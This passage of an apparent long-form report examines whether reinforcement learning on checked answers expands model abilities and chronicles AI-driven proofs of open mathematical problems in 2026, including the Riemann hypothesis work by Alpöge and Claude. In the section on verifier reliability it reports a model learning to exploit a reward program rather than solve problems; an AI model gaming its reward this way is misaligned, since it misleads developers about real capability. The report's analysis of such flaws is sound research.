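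*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence for the critics. Yang compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, giving each model eight attempts per problem. The starting models could all already reason at length. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or making fewer mistakes. Problems that the starting model could not solve accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points of the improvement on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and only five were confirmed. In most of the others, the starting model succeeded when given more attempts.

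### Where training has gone beyond the base model

Other experiments have found new ability, usually when the training problems were hard but not impossible for the base model. In ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. They reported higher pass@k on several kinds of puzzle, including some that the starting model never solved. Yang tested a later version, trained for 3,000 steps, and found little new ability in physics, though that version accounted for two of the five cases that held up. Longer training may help, but across the models Yang tested, the number of training steps did not predict how many new problems a model could solve.

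Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide a clearer example in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots by coloured patterns, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each, so ordinary pass-or-fail training produced no improvement. Giving partial credit for each test that a program passed led to an occasional full solution, and the researchers then switched back to pass-or-fail training. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose quickly to nearly 100%.

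This shows that checked answers can teach a model to do something it could not do before, but the puzzles all belonged to one family, and people had to design the partial credit. In separate tests with simulations of bouncing balls, trained models handled harder or combined versions of familiar problems but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a convincing explanation for the conflicting results. They pretrained small models entirely on artificial arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. Further training never improved pass@128 on problems of that length, which the models could nearly always solve given enough attempts. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the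 pretraining range, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42%. Problems of 17 to 20 operations were too hard to be useful for training. Yue and colleagues had mostly used familiar kinds of mathematics and programming, where a base model has less room to improve.

Models can learn to solve harder problems from checked answers when they first get a little outside help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems near the limit of what each of five models could solve in 256 attempts. They gave the models a few worked solutions from a stronger model, then trained them on checked answers, and repeated the process three times. Average pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose by 9.8 percentage points, while it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary training. Some of the gain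 must come from the stronger model's solutions, so the result is weaker evidence about what a leading model could learn without a better model's help.

Tools may help too. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. Some questions needed two searches in a row, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 and the trained model 81. The trained model solved five that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference small enough to be chance. A model trained to imitate expert searches for the same training questions solved only 73.

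The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because "new ability" is a matter of degree. A base model gives almost any text, including any proof, some tiny probability, but being able to write a proof is useless if it takes $10^{100}$ attempts. Improving reliability can also create new ability on long problems. If training raises the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 99.9%, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake rises from about 0.004% to 37%. The chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds rises from about 1% to almost 100%.

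*Composition-RL* (2026) found that training models on pairs of problems, where the second needed the answer to the first, also helped them solve chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy on the chains after training on pairs, compared with 40% after training on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. A model can therefore go well beyond its starting point by using known steps more reliably, even if it never learns a new kind of step.

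### What longer reasoning adds

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is. If it writes out its reasoning, it can do more computation before it answers, use earlier results in later steps, and correct mistakes. Developers can therefore improve a model's answers by letting it write for longer, without changing its parameters.

Comparing models under a tight token limit can make training look as if it has taught more than it has. Yang looked at problems where trained models had done better than the models they started from under a limit of 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%. On problems chosen in the same way at 8,000 tokens, raising the limit to 64,000 improved the starting models' score from 38% to 59%, still short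 of the trained models' 65%.

Thinking time mattered in Go as well. AlphaGo Zero was rated about 5,185 when it searched ahead, but only 3,055 when its network chose moves without searching, which is lower than the 3,739 rating of the version that beat Lee. Training and search also helped each other, because the network learned to immediately choose moves that had previously taken a long search to find.

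When a check is available during use, a system can also make many attempts and keep one that passes. A model that proves a theorem in 1% of its attempts will usually succeed within 256, and Lean will identify the successful proof. Without a check, the user has 256 answers and no sure way to choose. More attempts can't fully replace a better model, though. A model that succeeds once per million attempts would need about 700,000 to have an even chance of finding at least one proof.

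### Why the check must be reliable

A check has to be most reliable on the hardest problems, where correct answers are rare. Suppose a check passes every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If a model is right 10% of the time, about 92% of the answers that pass are correct. If it is right only 0.1% of the time, about 9% are correct, so training mostly reinforces mistakes.

Training can make this worse by teaching the model to produce answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. In one of Yang's experiments, a program rewarded a model for correctly describing the physical set-up of a problem. The model learned to exploit the program, and Yang could not measure whether the reward had helped it solve new problems. Checking only the final answer has a similar weakness, because a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that this was less common when correct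 steps were rewarded too.

Lean avoids most of these problems in mathematics, but few other subjects have a checker as strict. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on objective answers and automatic checks a "bottleneck of verifiability". Where developers must rely on human raters instead, they face the limit that Silver and Sutton describe.

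## How many open mathematical problems AI has solved, and at what rate

Training on checked answers should work especially well in mathematics, because answers there can be checked so strictly. Open problems are a good test of whether a model can exceed the people it learned from, because its training text contains no solution to imitate. In July 2025 the best AI systems could solve problems set for talented school students. By December 2026 AI had solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century. AI's success rate is harder to determine, because companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom say how many the models attempted.

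### From the Olympiad to the Erdős problems

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, whereas a year earlier people had translated the problems into the formal language Lean for AlphaProof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) compares this performance with that of the world's best high-school students. These were not open problems, since the people who set Olympiad problems already know the answers.

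AI's next successes were mostly on problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects these problems on a website and had catalogued nearly 1,000 by August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). They range from famous problems to ones that hardly anybody had tried. Erdős stated some of them ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of those.

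On Bloom's list, "open" means only that Bloom knows of no solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, when it had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. *AI for mathematics* (2026) reports that around 50 had been solved with AI's help by late March 2026, some with almost no human involvement.

The list had been shrinking before AI contributed much. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved", about five or six a month, though people had solved some of them years earlier. If nearly all of the 50 AI-assisted solutions came after August 2025, they arrived at about seven a month. That work was useful but had not yet changed the rate much.

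On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the first well-known open problem solved by AI. The 1946 problem is to find how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and arranging them as two equilateral triangles with a shared side gives five. Erdős thought that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model showed that it grows faster than that in some arrangements. Within days, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof Nexus had settled nine more Erdős problems, with proofs in Lean.

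### July to September 2026

On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's AI, Claude, had disproved the Jacobian conjecture. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, dates the problem to 1939 and reports that others had verified the result by the next morning. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, if a map passes a simple test showing it can be reversed near every point, another polynomial map reverses it everywhere.

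The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more disproofs from the same month. The 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture is about routing deliveries through a network without splitting any of them. The 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture proposed a limit on the number of points where the forces from a set of fixed electric charges cancel out.

On 1 August OpenAI published results on ten problems on whose main question no one had made progress for at least a decade. Its paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 of tokens, or about $200 each. People then prepared the papers with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean proof of each result.

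Two of the ten results settled three of the problems on Bloom's list. One of these, Erdős problem 183, asks for the largest number of points one can join to each other with lines of $k$ colours without making a triangle of a single colour. With two colours, the answer is five. The model proved that this number grows faster than exponentially as $k$ increases. Another of the ten results gave new limits on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions.

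Later in August, Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", according to Quanta Magazine. This means that overlapping maps with complex-number coordinates can cover the sphere and fit together smoothly. The ordinary sphere has such a structure, but mathematicians had tried for decades to find out whether the six-dimensional one does.

The Navier–Stokes problem followed on 8 September. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's models proved that it can. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof.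 Twelve hours before the proof was announced, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced solutions to several closely related problems, which he and Alpöge had found with help from AI.

### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) treats these groups as 372 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of them and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model had proved 42% of the results completely in Lean.

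| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

A Lean proof may cover only a special case, so the last row is not simply a subset of the one above it. The last row is also a poor estimate of how many results are correct, because a proof can be correct before anyone formalizes it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised more Lean proofs as they became available.

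OpenAI found mistakes in some papers and within a day had withdrawn three and revised 14, according to *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026), which cites the website Retraction Watch. These 17 were 2.4% of the papers, but the final error rate is probably higher, since specialists can take months to check a long proof. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release.

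Some of the results also depend on others. One 62-page paper addresses Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either would undermine the proof too.

Lucky searches for counterexamples can't explain most of the October results, because only 78 of the 372 (21%) were counterexamples. A computer can sometimes find a counterexample by trying many candidates, but a general proof has to cover every case.

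Most of the results did not need enormous computing power. OpenAI said a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them, according to the Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive service for individuals. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this cost between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt cost the same, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million on all 4,000 problems, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per published result.

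The importance of the problems is difficult to judge. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems. ProofAtlas compiled that list, *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), by having language models compare problems in pairs, and says it is not a consensus of experts. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but had no doubt that some uses would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

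### Why the number of attempts matters

If two companies each announce ten solved problems, but one tried 20 problems and the other tried 4,000, only the first company's model is likely to help with the next problem a mathematician brings to it. Readers can't tell this from the announcements unless both companies report how many problems they tried.

OpenAI did not report its success rate in August. The blog post *1st August 2026* (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many problems it had spent money on without solving. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried. At exactly those rates, ten solutions would imply between 200 and 1,000 attempts. If each failure also used about $200 of tokens, each solution would cost between $4,000 and $20,000. That is 20 to 100 times the $200 that the announcement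 suggests, though still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary.

The success rate also depends on which problems are chosen. Leech and colleagues contrast October's 9% with a 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. A drop that large is more likely to reflect harder problems than a worse model. A company could also raise its rate by leaving out problems it expected its model to fail.

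The model's 9% success rate is on problems that no person had solved, so failing one does not put it behind the best mathematicians. When it solved a problem, it succeeded where everyone who had tried had failed. That is less impressive if the problem was obscure than if experts had worked on it for decades.

### October to December 2026

Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October and translated it into Lean the next day, and OpenAI published both versions on 26 October. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension: Stein's restriction conjecture, which is also about waves, and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room one needs to turn a needle in every direction. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture only in 2025.

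The 6 October release had also included a faster way to multiply large matrices (square grids of numbers). The usual method takes about $n^3$ operations for two $n$-by-$n$ matrices, so doubling $n$ multiplies the work by eight. Over decades, mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2. OpenAI's model lowered the exponent to $9/4$, or 2.25, so doubling a very large $n$ multiplies the work by only about 4.8. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

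Four days earlier, Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that the points where the zeta function equals zero all have real part $1/2$, apart from a known set of exceptions. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers spread out. In October OpenAI's model had proved that no zero has a real part above $7/8$, which limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below $x$ to roughly $x^{7/8}$. The Riemann hypothesis reduces this limit to roughly $x^{1/2}$. For $x = 10^{24}$, the possible error falls from about $10^{21}$ to about $10^{12}$.

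Few people expected the proof so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the leading mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

On 2 December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about how often each possible "class group" occurs across a family of number systems. A class group measures how far a number system is from having unique factorisation. Among ordinary whole numbers, 6 has only the prime factors 2 and 3. If one also allows numbers that include $\sqrt{-5}$, 6 equals both $2 \times 3$ and $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$, and none of these four factors breaks down further.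 A team of AI agents did the work under a mathematician's guidance, and a computer checked the main theorems.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean checks every step, so an accepted proof can be wrong only if the checking software has a bug, however long the proof is. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million lines, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran several separate checkers on it the next day, so an undetected error would require all of those programs to fail at once. Alpöge posted a 76,000-line version on 25 November, and an outside mathematician confirmed it with computer checks.

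People still have to check the formal statement itself, because a small slip can change its meaning. Suppose someone formalizes the theorem that $x^3 + y^3 = z^3$ has no solution in positive whole numbers, but forgets to exclude zero. A model could then disprove the formal statement with $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$, and Lean would accept the disproof even though the original theorem is true.

Lean's conventions can cause less obvious mistakes. Lean defines $1/0$ as 0, and in the natural numbers it also defines $3 - 5$ as 0, so someone reading a formula in the ordinary way could misunderstand it. A reviewer should also check that a proof doesn't rely on an extra axiom, because one false axiom is enough to prove anything.

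This review is often short for a famous problem. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had proved it. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\; s \neq 1 \text{ and } s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\}, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Anyone who knows the problem can check this line and the definition of $\zeta$ without reading the proof. Leech and colleagues similarly argue that the formal statement of OpenAI's October result on the zeta function leaves little room for a mistake, because it takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition.

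Less familiar problems may rely on new definitions that only a few specialists can judge. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. The 42% of results with Lean proofs were almost certainly correct as formal theorems, but it was less certain that they answered the questions OpenAI had set.

A Lean proof doesn't have to be understandable. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true but still have to work out why.

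### The two Millennium problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded a prize for either of the Millennium problems that AI addressed in 2026. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced that they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem on the same day that Alpöge released the Riemann proof. Williams describes their solution as stronger than the one OpenAI released in September.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) describes the Riemann announcement as a moment of "enormous historic significance". But the institute expects that reaching a rigorous human understanding of the proof will be arduous. On Navier–Stokes, it refers to "claims" that the problem has been settled and says it is following how mathematicians' understanding develops.

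The institute acknowledges that computer checking was much less developed when it wrote its rules, but it still wants a solution to be both correct and broadly accepted because mathematicians understand it. The rules require publication, then at least two years for mathematicians to examine the solution. A prize for either problem is therefore unlikely before late 2028, but this delay is not evidence against the proofs.

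### Counting from a fixed list

One way to avoid misleading counts is to choose a list of problems first and then see how many AI solves. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives this as one purpose of the benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI hopes will supply "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's results. At the end of July 2026, the benchmark had 50 problems, grouped into several levels of importance.

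Each problem comes with its own program for checking solutions. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of +1s and −1s with 668 rows and columns in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Nobody had found one, but the program can check a candidate by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. In August a team of three people and Claude reported a solution, and Epoch provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI.

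In the latest count, from early August, Understanding AI reported that AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems (6%), mostly less interesting ones. The number is probably higher now. Epoch marked the Hadamard problem as solved on 12 August, and in September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. Epoch suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories.

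Epoch has removed problems from its list after AI solved them. In March 2026 it removed one because it decided that no solution would be worth publishing in its own right. In July it removed a problem about hypergraphs, solved by several models in the spring, which it considered not notable enough. If both had stayed, the August score would have been 5 out of 52, or nearly 10%. Epoch had reasonable grounds for removing them, but it is easier to judge a problem unimportant after a machine has solved it.

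djbinder's analysis, published on 2 December, uses a measure of importance that does not depend on what AI can solve. It ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, then counts when mathematicians or machines resolved them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months to December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. At the recent pace, a full year would bring 64, or 16 times the old record.

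djbinder also tested the idea that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the previous decade. The first share is close to the 21% in OpenAI's October release.

The number of mentions measures importance imperfectly, because some problems are mentioned often mainly because they are old or easy to state. Counting related problems separately can also inflate the number solved. The proof of local smoothing also settled the restriction and Kakeya conjectures, so a list with all three would record three successes for one proof. Neither weakness could plausibly explain a 16-fold increase over the old record.

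| Problems | Solved or advanced | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 4,000, by October | 372 | 9.3% |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems, by early August | 3 of 50 | 6% |
| djbinder's 100 most discussed, June to December | 32 | 32% |

The highest share in the table is for djbinder's list, even though it contains the most famous problems, on which AI might be expected to do worst. One reason is that those problems received more effort. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes alone, and several companies and many mathematicians worked on the best-known problems, whereas the October results took about three hours of computing each. Another reason is that the FrontierMath score came before the October release and the Riemann proof. FrontierMath also favours solutions that a special-purpose program can check, such as a matrix or a curve, so it would not measure much of AI's progress on general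 proofs.

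## Whether the new proofs contain new ideas, and how much people contributed

Someone can accept that the proofs of 2026 are correct and still doubt that the models contributed any new ideas. Sceptics claim that the models recombine techniques people invented, succeed on problems that happen to suit them, and depend on expert guidance for their best results. If all of this is true, AI has mostly finished work that mathematicians had almost finished, and its record is weak evidence on whether a model can exceed the people whose writing it learned from.

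| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The techniques are old | specialists can trace every step to earlier work, and joining the steps was routine | specialists find constructions they don't recognise, or reuse the method on other problems |
| The problems suit AI | successes fall into a few kinds, and companies hide their failures | a model solves a problem that people had named in advance as a hard test |
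| Experts did the hard part | the model fails without an expert's hints | the model succeeds with nothing but the problem |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence against the claim about problems. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that people had named the hypothesis for three decades as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. Before November, it was reasonable to ask whether the famous problems AI had solved were just the ones that turned out to be easy for it. That doubt is less reasonable for a problem people chose so far ahead. But this is only one problem, and OpenAI's model failed on about nine in ten of the problems it tried in October. The other two claims depend on how the models found their proofs.

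### Stepanov's argument

The proof that Alpöge and Claude found derives from a method the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov was working on an easier analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns equations in "clock arithmetic", where one keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime $p$.

When $p = 5$, the equation $y^2 = x^3 + x + 1$ has 8 solutions modulo $p$. If $x = 0$, the right-hand side is 1, which is the square of both 1 and 4, so there are two solutions. The values 2, 3 and 4 also give two each, and $x = 1$ gives none. For an equation of this type, the total always lies within $2\sqrt p$ of $p$, which here means within about 4.5 of 5. André Weil proved a general version of this rule in the 1940s. It resembles the Riemann hypothesis because both limit the error in a count to roughly the square root of the expected number.

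Stepanov's proof is simpler than Weil's and relies on repeated roots. The polynomial $(x-2)^3$ has the root 2 with multiplicity three. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ roots, counting repeats, so one of degree 12 whose roots are all triple can have only four different ones. The argument goes as follows:

1. Let $N$ be the number of values of $x$ that make the right-hand side of the equation a nonzero square.
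2. Build a polynomial that has every one of those values as a root, each with multiplicity $\ell$.
3. If its degree is $D$, then $N\ell \le D$, so $N \le D/\ell$.

The difficult step is building a polynomial with a low enough degree. Stepanov's construction gives

$$N \le \frac{p}{2} + C\left(\frac{p}{\ell} + \ell\right)$$

where $C$ depends only on the degree of the equation. If $p$ is about a million, the bracket is about 100,000 at $\ell = 10$ but only 2,000 at $\ell = 1{,}000$. The best multiplicity is roughly $\sqrt p$, and the error is then also roughly $\sqrt p$. The same method limits how many values of $x$ give a non-square. The two counts add up to nearly $p$, so an upper limit on one is a lower limit on the other, and Stepanov never has to prove a lower limit directly.

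Nothing in this argument applies directly to prime numbers. To check whether a root is repeated, one differentiates. For example, $(x-2)^3$ has a repeated root at 2, and its derivative, $3(x-2)^2$, is also zero there. But a whole number such as 12 has no derivative, and Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that multiplicity has no obvious meaning over the integers. Anyone who wanted to use Stepanov's method on the original hypothesis had to find a substitute for multiplicity.

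### From 6 October to 16 November

The timeline in Alpöge's announcement begins with another AI's argument against Siegel zeros, in one of the papers that OpenAI released on 6 October. Siegel zeros are hypothetical zeros extremely close to 1 that had troubled number theorists for decades. Alpöge recognised the argument as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity, though a stronger result in the same release already ruled out such zeros. The timeline ends 41 days later, on 16 November, with the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to related functions that determine, for example, how many primes end in 3.

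According to the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge began with a simplified problem (a "toy setting") in which two quite different ideas appeared, and set out to combine them. One idea was new and gave a very simple proof of a famous relative of the hypothesis, apparently the finite-field version. Alpöge then guided Claude to the corresponding case for the primes.

There they had to control a sum of the von Mangoldt function $\Lambda(n)$, which equals $\ln p$ if $n$ is a power of the prime $p$ and 0 otherwise. Up to 10, the function is nonzero at 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the sum is about 7.8. Up to a large number $X$, the sum is close to $X$, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that the error is at most roughly $\sqrt X$.

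Alpöge and Claude considered theta lifts as a substitute for multiplicity. These act on automorphic forms, which are functions that stay essentially unchanged under infinitely many transformations, much as a wallpaper pattern looks the same when shifted. A theta lift turns an automorphic form with one kind of symmetry into a form with another kind. Each lift could imitate one unit of multiplicity, and one can apply lifts one after another.

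Claude suggested a chain of about $\sqrt X$ lifts for a sum up to $X$. When $X$ is $10^{12}$, that is a million lifts in a row, whereas number theorists normally work with a few. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but added that the length could hardly have been anything else. Both reactions make sense in light of Stepanov's argument, where the best multiplicity was also about the square root of the number that set the problem's size.

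The lifts go into a determinant, a single number computed from a square grid of values. Comparing an upper and a lower limit on this determinant leaves an estimate for the sum over primes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, describes how the hypothesis follows from that estimate:

1. The estimate stops a weighted version of the error from rising much above $x^{1/2}$ throughout certain ranges of $x$, however far out one looks. It sets no limit on how far the error can fall.
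2. A zero with real part $\beta$ greater than $1/2$ would make the error swing up and down again and again by about $x^\beta$. With $\beta = 0.6$ and $x = 10^{20}$, the upward swings would reach about $10^{12}$, while the estimate allows only a little over $10^{10}$. No such zero can exist.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line at $1/2$, so a zero at 0.4 would require one at 0.6. This rules out zeros on the left as well.

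The analysis in steps 2 and 3 is well understood. The hard part is proving the estimate, and a one-sided bound is enough, as it was for Stepanov.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

| Contribution | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The argument against Siegel zeros | OpenAI's model |
| Seeing Stepanov's method in it | Alpöge |
| Choosing two ideas to combine | Alpöge |
| Finding the corresponding situation for the primes | Alpöge, guiding Claude |
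| A chain of about $\sqrt X$ theta lifts | Claude |
| Most of the technical work on automorphic forms | Claude |
| The Lean proof | Alpöge and Claude |

This division relies on Alpöge's own account, which gives Claude a great deal of credit. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and, according to Maier, began trading on the stock market the day before the announcement. Alpöge calls the cynical reading of that timing false. Alpöge may have a commercial reason to exaggerate Claude's part, but also has a strong personal reason to play it down, having hoped since childhood to solve this problem.

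Claude did much more than fill gaps in a person's plan. The clearest evidence is that Alpöge could not explain the whole proof when it appeared. Maier reports that nobody could, and Alpöge admits to having little mastery of the kind of automorphic forms it uses. An expert who had worked out the argument and given Claude the details could have explained it. Alpöge also describes the $\sqrt X$ suggestion as one of tens of similar surprises.

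But Alpöge's choices of direction may have been essential. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), says Alpöge may be the best person at getting new theorems out of AI, but he does not know how much of this is due to skill and how much to having access to better models and more computing power. One could test whether Alpöge's guidance was necessary by giving the same model OpenAI's October papers and asking it to prove the hypothesis without a mathematician to suggest where to look. If it succeeded, his guidance would have saved time but not been necessary. If it repeatedly failed, the claim that experts still did an essential part would be much stronger.

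Authors can record who contributed what to a proof. An August paper on the zeta function, Claude (2026), names Claude as its author and credits it with both the argument and its verification. According to its first page, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, while Ralph Furman and Alpöge studied the result, put it in context and took responsibility for communicating it.

### What number theorists think of the Riemann proof

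Early readers were struck by how much existing mathematics the proof uses. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote on the day of the announcement that the proof appeared to need the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and symmetry. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The claim that models build on human work is right, because Claude could not have assembled the proof without that theory.

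The method also seems to contain an idea that others can use. Each number system has its own zeta function, and the ordinary zeta function is the one for the fractions. Nine days after Alpöge's announcement, Axiom Math (2026), in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, proved the corresponding hypothesis for a large class of these systems, including the numbers $a + b\sqrt 2$ with $a$ and $b$ fractions. The proof keeps the determinant and the chain of lifts but makes the comparison on different geometric objects, chosen to suit each system. A proof that worked only through a series of lucky accidents would be hard to extend this way.

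The 76,000-line version showed that much of the original proof's length was unnecessary. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, credits that version to Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude. They also made a 300,000-line version that is easier to read. Alpöge had predicted that the argument would become much simpler.

Explaining the proof in ordinary mathematical language is taking longer. By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical terms. It does not prove any of the thirteen outright, so a reader still has to rely on the Lean version for the hardest part. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to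 hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### Results from a single prompt

Expert guidance explains much less about OpenAI's October results, almost all of which came from one agent working from one prompt. People mainly chose the problem, wrote the prompt and trained the model, whereas Alpöge spent weeks going back and forth with Claude over the Riemann hypothesis.

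A prompt that suggested a promising method, rather than just saying "Prove this conjecture", could save a model from a long search. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with summaries of the model's attempts, so outsiders can't tell how much help the other prompts gave. The unpublished prompts probably didn't contain the main ideas, because OpenAI would have needed people who already knew how to solve hundreds of open problems in many different fields.

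#### The zero-free strip

The most celebrated October result, a 199-page proof about the zeros of the zeta function, was an exception. OpenAI said that its standard procedure did not produce this proof, so people may have guided the model more, or the model may simply have had more computing power.

The nontrivial zeros all lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a sliver along each edge, which gets narrower farther up the strip. The new proof excludes real parts above $7/8$ and, by symmetry, below $1/8$, which together make up a quarter of the strip.

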